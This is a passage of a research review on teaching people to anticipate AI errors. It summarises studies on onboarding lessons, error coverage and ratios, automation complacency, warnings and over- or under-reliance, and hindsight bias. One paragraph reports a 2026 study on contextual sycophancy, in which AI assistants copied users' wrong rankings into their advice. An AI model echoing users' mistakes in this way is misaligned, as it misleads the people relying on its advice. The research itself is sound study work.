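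Several participants credited the order of the steps instead. Before using the tool, most had started from ways the technology could go wrong. Afterwards, more started from a particular use, asked whom it would affect, and only then looked for harms. One said that this had replaced "just sort of bouncing around". A deployer could teach that sequence in a few minutes without using any incidents. But the written guide also had a sequence of steps, and it did not raise the count.

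### Teaching people where a model fails

A failure pattern, such as "this detector misses traffic lights on motorways at night", summarises many failure cases, each of which describes one event. Patterns are less vivid than cases, but a researcher can check them against a model's record, including the times the model was right.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that finds patterns in when people wrongly accept or ignore an AI's advice, and teaches people those patterns. In one of the study's two tasks, people had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with advice from an image-recognition model. The researchers first recorded when 25 people accepted or ignored the model's advice. A program then placed the images in a mathematical space, with similar images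 close together, and searched for regions where people tended to make the wrong choice about whether to accept the advice.

A language model then described each neighbourhood in words. To make the description more precise, the program looked for an image outside the neighbourhood that matched the description well and one inside that matched it badly, then prompted the language model to try again. For example, "motorways at night" became "uncongested motorways at night" because the first description also matched busy roads outside the neighbourhood.

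Each neighbourhood became a short lesson. The learner first judged an image with the model's advice and found out whether they and the model were right. The learner then saw the description, a recommendation to use or ignore the model in such situations, the model's accuracy there, and a gallery of similar images. At the end, learners repeated the lessons they had got wrong. This resembles the ShadowBox method, except that learners compared their answers with the facts instead of with a panel's opinion.

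In the second task, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects with advice from GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that powered ChatGPT in 2023. The model explained each answer in one sentence. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct in both tasks.

| | Road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
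| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| After lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| After practice without descriptions or advice | 80.4 | not tested |
| Advice on screen, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| After lessons, with advice on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The lessons raised accuracy on the road images by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons) but made no detectable difference on the exam questions.

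Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the gain on images was not just due to familiarity with the task, because practice without the descriptions did not produce a significant improvement. This inference is weak because people who practised without descriptions still scored 3.2 points above those with no training, and only 2.2 points below those who took the full lessons. With about 50 people in each group, a difference of 2.2 points could easily be chance. Some of the descriptions were also so broad that they probably told learners little. One covered city streets and motorways with varying weather, traffic and signs, which describes most driving. Learners may have gained more from seeing examples and finding out whether the model was right than from the descriptions.

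Showing advice on screen without lessons had different results in the two tasks. On the exam questions, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.8% and each answer took about six seconds longer, although the fall in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.101). On the road images, people who saw only the advice scored 4.2 points higher than those who had neither advice nor lessons, also not a significant difference. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reports that advice alone made people perform worse, which fits the exam results but not the road image results. Hussein Mozannar suggests that the advice confused people and that people dislike being told what to do.

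The outcome in this study was team accuracy, the share of questions that a person and a model together answer correctly. It depends on when the person relies on the model, so it is closer to what a deployer wants than a list of harms is. Ignoring good advice lowers team accuracy, as does following bad advice.

### Coverage and error ratio

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines why the lessons had not worked for the exam questions. The model's errors may have had no pattern, the program may have described the patterns badly, or people may have learned something that team accuracy did not capture.

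To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues use two measures:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose that a benefits office checks 1,000 of its chatbot's answers and finds 100 wrong and 900 right. Sixty of the answers were about backdated claims, and 24 of those were wrong. The coverage of this pattern is 24/100, or 0.24, and its error ratio is 24/36, or 0.67. An error ratio r means that a share r/(1 + r) of the answers are wrong, so the chatbot errs on 40% of questions about backdated claims, compared with 10% overall. The office could compare this with two other patterns:

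| Pattern | Wrong answers | Right answers | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated claims | 24 | 36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Anything about money | 80 | 520 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Claimants with two surnames | 3 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.00 |

Stopping the chatbot from answering questions about money would prevent 80 of the 100 errors but lose 520 correct answers. The surname pattern is a much better sign of an error but would prevent only three. Backdated claims are the best candidate for a lesson, because staff could prevent about a quarter of the errors by answering 60 questions themselves. In signal detection terms, coverage is the hit rate of someone who flags every question that fits the pattern. That person's false alarm rate would be 4% for backdated claims and 58% for money.

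Stringham and colleagues treat an error ratio of 0.5 (one wrong answer in three) as high enough to teach people about. They point out that the right cut-off depends on how harmful an error is, and that in medical diagnosis even one wrong answer in four might justify a warning.

By this standard, GPT-3.5-turbo had patterns worth teaching. It exceeded the cut-off in every mathematics subject of the exam and in two health subjects, which together accounted for 36.7% of its errors in health. On 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one requires, GPT-3.5-turbo had five weak skills that accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a newer and better model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. There was therefore less to teach about GPT-4o, and most of its errors fell outside any pattern that met the cut-off.

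Describing the patterns was harder. The researchers scored how well descriptions from several automatic methods matched the known weak subjects, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). They considered descriptions that scored 4 detailed enough for teaching, while those that scored 3 often left out something important. For GPT-3.5-turbo's errors in exam mathematics, Mozannar and colleagues' method scored 2.4. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored 4.5. The participants in 2023 may therefore have learned poor descriptions of real patterns.

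A deployer with a log of checked answers could try the simpler method in an afternoon. The deployer should then calculate the error ratio itself, because a language model given only wrong answers has no data on how often the same kind of question is answered correctly.

### Why team accuracy and error prediction can disagree

The third possibility was that participants had learned where the model fails but could do little about it. Suppose ten exam questions fit a pattern and the model gets four of them right. A person who trusts the model scores four. After training, the same person expects the model to fail on these questions and answers without it, but also gets only four right. The person now predicts the model's errors much better, but team accuracy is unchanged. If the person had got only three right alone, training would have lowered the score by one.

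The lessons helped with the road images but not with the exam, possibly because the road task had only two possible answers. Anyone who knew the model was wrong about whether there was a traffic light also knew the correct answer, while rejecting the model's answer to an exam question still left three options. People were also about as good as the model at spotting traffic lights, but about 20 points worse at the exam questions.

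Mozannar and colleagues mention the same 20-point gap and add that the model's explanations were convincing. In MIT News, the researchers gave a slightly different account, in which the explanations already conveyed whether to trust the answer, which would have left the lessons less to add. The study tested neither idea.

Team accuracy can also rise without any improvement in prediction. Someone who copied the model's answer to every exam question would score about 73%, compared with about 53% without the model, without knowing which answers were wrong. Practice can also make people better at the task itself. This is another reason for caution about the road images, because people may have learned to see traffic lights in blurred photographs.

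For many deployers, error prediction is a more useful measure than team accuracy because they can check answers they doubt. A clerk who suspects that a chatbot is wrong about backdated claims can look up the rule or ask a colleague, while the participants in the exam experiment had only their own knowledge to rely on. If nobody at the office has time to check, team accuracy is the more realistic measure.

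### Predicting errors after a lesson

Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam experiment with error prediction as the outcome. For each question, 20 participants said whether they would use the model, would not use it, or were uncertain, rather than answering the question themselves. They judged 20 questions, took lessons on the patterns from the 2023 study, and then judged the same questions again in a different order.

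Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average gain was large (d = 0.88) and statistically significant (p = 0.0009). People without a graduate-level background in computer science improved by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for those with one. Of the four studies, this one measured the outcome closest to anticipation, and its result is the most encouraging.

The results also varied greatly between subjects, as this selection shows:

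| | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Questions that fit no taught pattern | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

According to the lessons, the model tended to do well at sociology and badly at elementary mathematics. Participants improved at both. If they had only become more suspicious of the model, they would have improved at mathematics and got worse at sociology. The improvement in both subjects is some evidence that participants got better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, although the researchers did not report hits and false alarms separately.

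The losses show how a lesson can mislead. No taught pattern mentioned moral scenarios, which are questions about whether someone's behaviour is wrong. Participants expected the model to fail on 16 of their attempts at these questions before the lessons, and on only three afterwards. Stringham and colleagues think that people treated the questions as sociology, where they had learned that the model was reliable. Similarly, they may have treated statistics and machine learning as mathematics and become too suspicious. These participants remembered the lesson but applied it where it did not belong. The negotiation experiments could not detect this kind of error because the taught strategy was always a good idea in the test.

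A deployer could make the same mistake after studying the Air Canada case. They might conclude that chatbots are dangerous for refund questions but safe for questions about opening hours, and then approve one that tells patients when a clinic is open, even though the clinic's hours change every holiday and nobody updates the page that lists them.

Several features of the experiment probably made the overall gain look larger than it was. Participants saw the same questions twice, and no comparison group saw them twice without lessons in between. Some participants would presumably have improved just by thinking about the questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited through the researchers' own network. The researchers had first tried paid online workers but, in a second pilot, trusted the answers of only two out of six.

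The scoring is also a problem. For questions that fitted no taught pattern, the correct response was to recognise that no lesson applied. Participants could not have known this before they saw the patterns, which is presumably why they initially scored zero. The rise to 0.63 is therefore weak evidence of how well they understood the model. Stringham and colleagues also write that the final test evaluated whether people chose the correct options "based on the onboarding", meaning the lessons. To that extent, a high score shows that people had learned the lessons. Unless the lessons were accurate, it does not show that they could predict the model's errors.

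A better version of the study would give half of the participants a lesson on a different topic, test everyone on new questions, and score each prediction against the model's actual answer. These changes would not be expensive, since the whole study cost $390.

### What has followed

These results are specific to the models of their time. "Do not use the model for elementary mathematics" was sensible advice about GPT-3.5-turbo, but someone who still followed it in late 2026 would reject many correct answers. The finding that people can learn a model's weak points in about an hour may last, as long as somebody keeps a list of them up to date.

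Lessons about broad types of failure may stay accurate longer than lessons about the subjects a chatbot is weak in. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) sorted failures in 100,000 chatbot conversations into eight types. In most failures, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the original answers, from around 2024, with answers from three current models, failures became much rarer, but the mix of types seemed to stay about the same. However, a type that occurs in every field is less help to a deployer deciding which questions to keep away from a chatbot.

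Some newer experiments teach people how to work with AI in general. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared students who had attended an AI literacy workshop with a control group as both used a language model for a science task. Trained students accepted vague suggested prompts 51.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the control group. When they did accept one, they asked follow-up questions about twice as often. Both groups judged the model's answers more accurately when the prompt was specific, and the difference was larger among trained students. Training therefore seems to have helped students recognise errors mainly when they had asked a specific question.

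*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines the tendency of AI assistants to go along with a user's mistakes. Sixty people ranked items by their importance for survival, first alone and then with an assistant, both before and after training in how to write prompts. After the training, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less often and gave better advice. But users' mistakes still carried over into its answers, and the researchers concluded that training alone may not be enough.

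*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents the closest successor to Farsight, a tool that matches a proposed product with past incidents. The tool compares the product with 2,034 incidents by features such as the technology, setting and intended users, and by the wording of their descriptions. It then shows the five best matches, with scenarios of how something similar could happen with the new product. People rarely think of the right precedent unaided, and the tool could help by searching for it.

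Tang and colleagues report that their tool's matches beat those of a generic method in 86.2% of comparisons, but a language model judged most of these comparisons and people checked only a sample. Matches that look relevant also may not help anyone foresee a failure. Twenty-one people familiar with AI tried the tool on a product, and their diagrams and comments suggested that they considered a broader range of risks and used incidents more often to justify their judgments. Nobody checked whether those judgments were right. Participants also suggested further grounds for comparison, including how the earlier system had failed. Comparing failures this way might help the tool find incidents involving systems that look different from the product but share an underlying weakness.

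None of these researchers followed working deployers from a lesson to their next decision, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The Google employees were the most like working deployers, since they built AI applications themselves, but the researchers chose the summarisers for them and nobody had to approve or reject anything. None of the four main studies tested people more than a few days after the lesson. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) notes that the effect of training people to resist misinformation begins to wear off after about 13 days without a refresher, so a deployer who takes a course in January and reviews a proposal in June might remember little of the course.

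Participants in the exam experiments judged one question at a time, whereas a manager at a benefits office decides whether a chatbot should answer thousands of future questions. Knowing that the chatbot gets 40% of questions about backdated claims wrong helps only if the manager can also estimate how many such questions people will ask and what happens to a claimant who believes a wrong answer.

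## Experiencing failures, being warned of them, and trusting too little

People who took the lessons on road images learned about the model's weak spots by seeing it make mistakes and by reading descriptions of where it tended to make them. A course on failure cases relies mostly on descriptions. Long before chatbots became common, psychologists who study automation found that people who have experienced a failure are better prepared for the next one of the same kind than people who have only heard that failures can happen. But people who have watched a system fail may stop using it where it works well.

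### Complacency and the errors it causes

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it seems to work. The usual example is a pilot who trusts the autopilot so much that he stops watching the instruments. Complacency can lead to omission errors, in which the system fails to raise an alarm and the person doesn't notice the problem, and commission errors, in which the system gives wrong advice and the person follows it.

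Suppose a benefits office uses an AI assistant that flags incomplete claim forms and lists what is missing. A clerk makes an omission error by passing an unsigned form because the assistant did not flag it, and a commission error by asking a claimant for an unnecessary document because the assistant listed it. Managers can make a similar mistake by treating a month without complaints as evidence that a chatbot is accurate. Customers often do not know that an answer was wrong, so they may not complain.

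### An experiment with a simulated spacecraft

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared a warning alone with a warning plus first-hand experience. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students supervised a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system, which keeps cabin conditions such as oxygen and pressure within a safe range.

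An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its work by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. They also had two side tasks, so checking took time away from other work.

In a four-hour session on the first day, the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand. On the second day, the researchers introduced the aid, warned everyone that it could fail, and told them to cross-check it. The students then trained with the aid on ten faults. It handled all ten correctly for one group, but for the other it raised no alarm for two and diagnosed the remaining eight correctly. Students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

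The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the last and dealt correctly with the rest. A student made an omission error if they did not react to a fault the aid had missed before the system reached an extremely critical state.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
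| Did not notice the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The warning alone protected few students at the first missed fault. By the second, the groups no longer differed, presumably because the students who had only been warned about failures had now experienced one, as the others had in training. But most of the students who had only been warned let a fault become critical before they learned from it.

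The groups were very small, and the percentages correspond to about 8 of 10 students against 2 of 11 at the first missed fault. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but its true size is uncertain. The students' clicks also support the result. When the aid reported nothing wrong, those who had experienced missed alarms looked up information about 19 times a minute, compared with about 14 for the others.

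At the end, 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Neither group had seen a wrong diagnosis in training, and on average both checked only about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. Students who caught the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, while those who missed it had checked 49%. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked all the readings needed to recognize that it was wrong.

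### Protection against one type of failure

In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses during training instead of failing to raise alarms. As Bahner and colleagues describe it, these participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that failures might occur, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. In both experiments, people became more careful only about the function they had seen fail.

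Students who had experienced missed alarms had also seen the aid diagnose eight faults correctly, so they had no particular reason to doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues think it is desirable for people to be able to trust one function and distrust another. But training on one type of failure may leave people unprepared for other types, so the researchers recommend that training include failures of every automated function.

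A deployer's systems can have many functions. For example, an agent might read a clinic's email, look up the booking rules, draft a reply and send it. Staff who have studied a case about a wrong draft may start reading drafts carefully but still not notice that the agent has skipped a tenth of the emails.

A larger experiment tested whether seeing a wrong diagnosis protects people against the next one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students and warned all of them to check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an error before followed it (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The evidence is not overwhelming, since there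 were only 11 errors in total and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05.

The early error also had a lasting effect on trust. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen the error checked 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Trust among those who had seen the error fell sharply and recovered slowly as the aid got diagnoses right, but never reached the level of students who had seen no error.

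Checking was not always enough. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened all the information that contradicted it, but four of those five seemed not to have taken it in. Similarly, if a deployer makes staff open the source document before approving an AI system's answer, it could have a complete record of checks even though staff paid little attention to what they opened.

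These experiments are limited as evidence about failure cases because the warning was general, whereas a case describes what happened, in what order and with what result. No group read an account of an operator who had relied on the aid while it missed a fault, and such an account might have worked better than the warning. The students who experienced missed alarms also learned how common they were (two in ten faults), while the others knew only that failures were possible. Some of the benefit of experience may therefore come from knowing how often the aid fails, which a written case could also report.

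### Warnings about AI errors

Newer experiments have tested written warnings with AI systems, and the results conflict. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematics puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong. They randomly assigned 19 students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its errors. Reading it took about four minutes. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

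| | General introduction | Text with limitations and errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The longer text nearly doubled the rate at which students rejected correct advice (p = 0.025). Its effect on the acceptance of wrong advice is unclear, and could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Calculated from these averages, d′ is about 0.73 for students who read the introduction and 0.37 for those who read the longer text, so the longer text seems to have made students warier without making them better at telling correct advice from wrong. Students still reported feeling better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so a course organiser who relied on a questionnaire would have judged the text a success.

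Across both groups, students found the right answer in only 22 of the 69 cases where they rejected a wrong recommendation. Students who took longer to decide accepted less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice.

Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments with better results. In one, a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In another, researchers reduced over-reliance by briefly warning people that a system performed worse on unfamiliar data, which let them know when to be suspicious.

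Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, also found benefits. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a fictional disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system advised them on 60 samples and kept making the same type of error. Participants then classified 25 samples alone, which showed whether they had picked up the system's bias.

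In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group learned that the system was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. The figures are equivalent, but emphasising the errors did more to reduce how often people followed wrong advice and later repeated the system's mistakes. A deployer that tells staff a chatbot is "95% accurate" could therefore try telling them that one answer in twenty is wrong. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to pick up the bias. In the third, warnings gave some protection, but people who had the system's advice still made more errors than people who worked without it.

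*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified geometric shapes or tried to tell real images from AI-generated ones, using AI advice that became less accurate as the experiment went on. Telling them to question every piece of advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

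Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. Anyone who looked carefully at the tissue samples could see when the system was wrong, so a warning only had to make people look. Students who cannot solve a puzzle cannot check the advice this way, and a warning may make them reject more of it, both correct and incorrect. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a warning about the Air Canada chatbot would be more useful to an employee with the bereavement policy open than to one who has to guess which answers are wrong.

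More training does not necessarily remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to critically evaluate a model's output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

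Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

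The trial did not include doctors without the training, who might have done even worse, so it cannot show whether the training helped. The result does show that a deployer cannot assume staff will catch a model's errors just because they attended a course, even one much longer than a typical failure review.

### Examples of what an AI system gets wrong

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 people in the United Kingdom one of five introductions to an AI system that assesses whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The first contained no examples. The second showed two high-confidence predictions, the third showed two low-confidence predictions, and the fourth showed one of each. The fifth also demonstrated that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

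Participants then saw 15 predictions and rated how much they trusted each one and how accurate they thought it was. Ventura and colleagues compared these ratings with six measures of the system's performance. Positive and negative examples made no detectable difference. Compared with the introduction without examples, demonstrating the limitation made a significant difference on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. It had no clear effect on participants' trust in the system as a whole.

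This is only weak evidence against failure cases. The negative examples were predictions the system was unsure about, and they included no account of a patient being harmed. The demonstration was closer to a failure pattern, because it showed people what kind of photograph might cause problems.

Participants' judgments did not improve over the 15 predictions either, but the researchers never told them which predictions were right. Using an AI system may teach people little about its errors if nobody tells them when it is wrong.

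Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of predictions explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the system's performance, while the introductions explained about 3%. That comparison is partly misleading because the system performed better on some sets than on others, so the distance would vary between sets even if everyone gave identical ratings. In the trust ratings themselves, the sets explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions 5.4%.

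In an experiment reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. Participants predicted whether each attempt would succeed and then saw the result. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants could then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

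The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error in ten attempts, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants expected the tool to succeed as often for them as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. That value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. Even the people who had seen one error bid well below 45 cents. But participants had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool.

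The average bid did not differ reliably between failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) and failures on complex ones (25 cents). The researchers had expected failures on simple tasks to put people off more, because such failures are more surprising. Average bids measure how much people wanted to use the tool, not whether they had learned which diagrams it would get wrong.

### Losing trust in correct advice

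Researchers at Delft University of Technology hoped that finding an AI system's errors would teach people when to rely on it. Their study, *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI system's advice with the most influential words highlighted, and gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews, had a training session with eight more, and then judged another ten.

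Three groups spent the training session "debugging" the system. They marked whether its advice was right, corrected the highlighting and received feedback on each review. These groups saw the reviews in different orders, and one began with those the system got wrong. A control group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. The table shows results before and after debugging.

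| | All debugging groups | Group that saw wrong advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 38% → 30% | 43% → 29% |
| Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | 64% → 61% | 59% → 61% |

After debugging, people used less of the correct advice and were no better at resisting the wrong advice. The overall fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but most of the other changes were not. He and colleagues also found no significant difference between the changes in the four groups, including the control group. Fatigue may therefore explain some of the decline, since participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study.

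The training made the system look less accurate than it was. He and colleagues chose the debugging reviews so that its advice was right only half the time, while it was right 80% of the time in the main task. They wanted to encourage critical thinking without revealing how good the system was. But people who treated the training as a fair sample would have relied on the system too little. A casebook that contains only failures is even less representative.

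Under-reliance was the larger problem here. Participants already trusted the system too little, and more suspicion could only make this worse. On average, they thought the system had been right on about 5.8 of the ten reviews in each round, when it had been right on eight. With its help they judged 64% of the reviews correctly, so most would have done better by always following its advice.

In the spacecraft simulation, students became less trusting only of the function that had failed. They could easily tell the two functions apart because one raised an alarm and the other gave a diagnosis. Correct and incorrect advice about a hotel review can look alike, so people who become suspicious may be unable to limit their suspicion to the bad advice. A failure case is more likely to help if it gives readers a recognisable boundary between where the system fails and where it works, as the best lessons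 on GPT-3.5-turbo's weak subjects did.

Trust can also be slow to return when a system improves. TRR 318 reports that in Peters and Scharlau's experiments, participants trusted the AI less as its advice got worse, but their confidence did not fully recover when the advice got better. When a developer replaces a model with a more accurate one, a deployer's staff who learned to distrust the old model may keep redoing the new one's work by hand.

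The way a system displays its advice can move the threshold in the other direction. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of displaying AI advice in an experiment. People followed 67.8% of the correct advice with one display and 77.4% with another, but the share of wrong advice they rejected was 43.8% with the first and 35.4% with the second. The second display led people to agree with the system more often without making them noticeably better at telling when it was right.

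Whether a deployer should worry more about over-reliance or under-reliance depends on its staff and systems. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI. The teams failed to adopt correct help in 3.9% of the cases where it was available, and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. A general warning against trusting AI would have addressed the rarer error. But when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, they misled people more than 10% of the time, so a deployer that uses one model to check another might want to warn its staff that both can be wrong in the same way. Teams that were good at answering questions were not necessarily good at using AI.

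### Practising what to do with a doubt

Teaching people what to do when they doubt an answer can reduce the harm that suspicion causes. The school workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* took this approach with French pupils aged 13 to 15. In two hours, they learned how language models work and fail, discussed faulty answers, and practised in small groups. For each exercise, they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question if necessary. Two days later, they and a control group used a chatbot to solve science problems that the workshop had not covered.

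Trained pupils accepted fewer of the vague prompts that the researchers suggested (51.5% against 66.7%), but about as many of the well-specified ones (74.4% against 79.2%, a difference that could be chance). This looks better than a general rise in suspicion, but the evidence that trained pupils were better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart is weak. Their average d′, a measure of this ability, was 0.53, against 0.28 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

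The groups differed more clearly in how pupils did after rejecting a good prompt. In the control group, pupils who replaced one with their own wording tended to give worse final answers. Trained pupils did not, which suggests that the practice had made unnecessary doubt less harmful. Trained pupils also scored slightly higher overall, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against the control group's 10.3.

These results come from 116 pupils. Another 27 attended the workshop but missed the test. The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. The workshop combined explanation, examples and practice, so the results don't show which part helped.

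Managers can also reduce the harm from their own doubts by testing them. A manager who doubts that an appointment agent will follow a clinic's new booking rules could give it twenty requests that the old and new rules treat differently. If the agent handles them all correctly, the manager has spent an hour on the test and avoided abandoning a useful system.

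## Hindsight and outcome bias in reviewing a failure

People who review a failure already know how it ended, unlike a manager testing an appointment agent, who does not know beforehand whether it will pass. This knowledge can cause hindsight bias, which makes the outcome seem more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

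### Telling the biases apart

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) uses a medical case that separates outcome bias from hindsight bias. A 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the man dies.

A reader who calls the physician's decision bad, but would have called it good if the man had lived, shows outcome bias. The reader may do this without hindsight bias, because the case states the risk and the reader may accept that it was 8%. A reader who insists that the man's death was likely all along, but still thinks the physician reasoned well, shows hindsight bias without outcome bias. In a real failure review nobody knows the exact risk, so a group can combine the two biases by overestimating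 how likely the failure was and then blaming someone for ignoring that risk.

### Experiments on hindsight bias

In *Hindsight bias*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls that Paul Meehl's skeptical essay about case discussion, "Why I do not attend case conferences," inspired his doctoral research on hindsight bias.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing which had happened. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as true. The outcome was different for each group, so three of the four read a false ending.

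Students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The average for a Gurkha victory, which never happened, was 21.3% among students who read no ending and 38.4% among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered several events, people who thought an outcome had happened rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

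That increase could be reasonable, since learning who won a war tells you something about the two armies. So Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. When students guessed what uninformed students had answered, their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, when these people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

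FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 results, from 2021, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found an average effect of 0.39. Hindsight bias therefore seems real but moderate, and a group reviewing a particular case may show little of it.

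### Experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey gave 20 American undergraduates 15 medical cases, including the heart operation, and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Most of the cases came in pairs that differed only in how they ended. On average, students rated decisions 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure. The physician's decision to operate on the heart received an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

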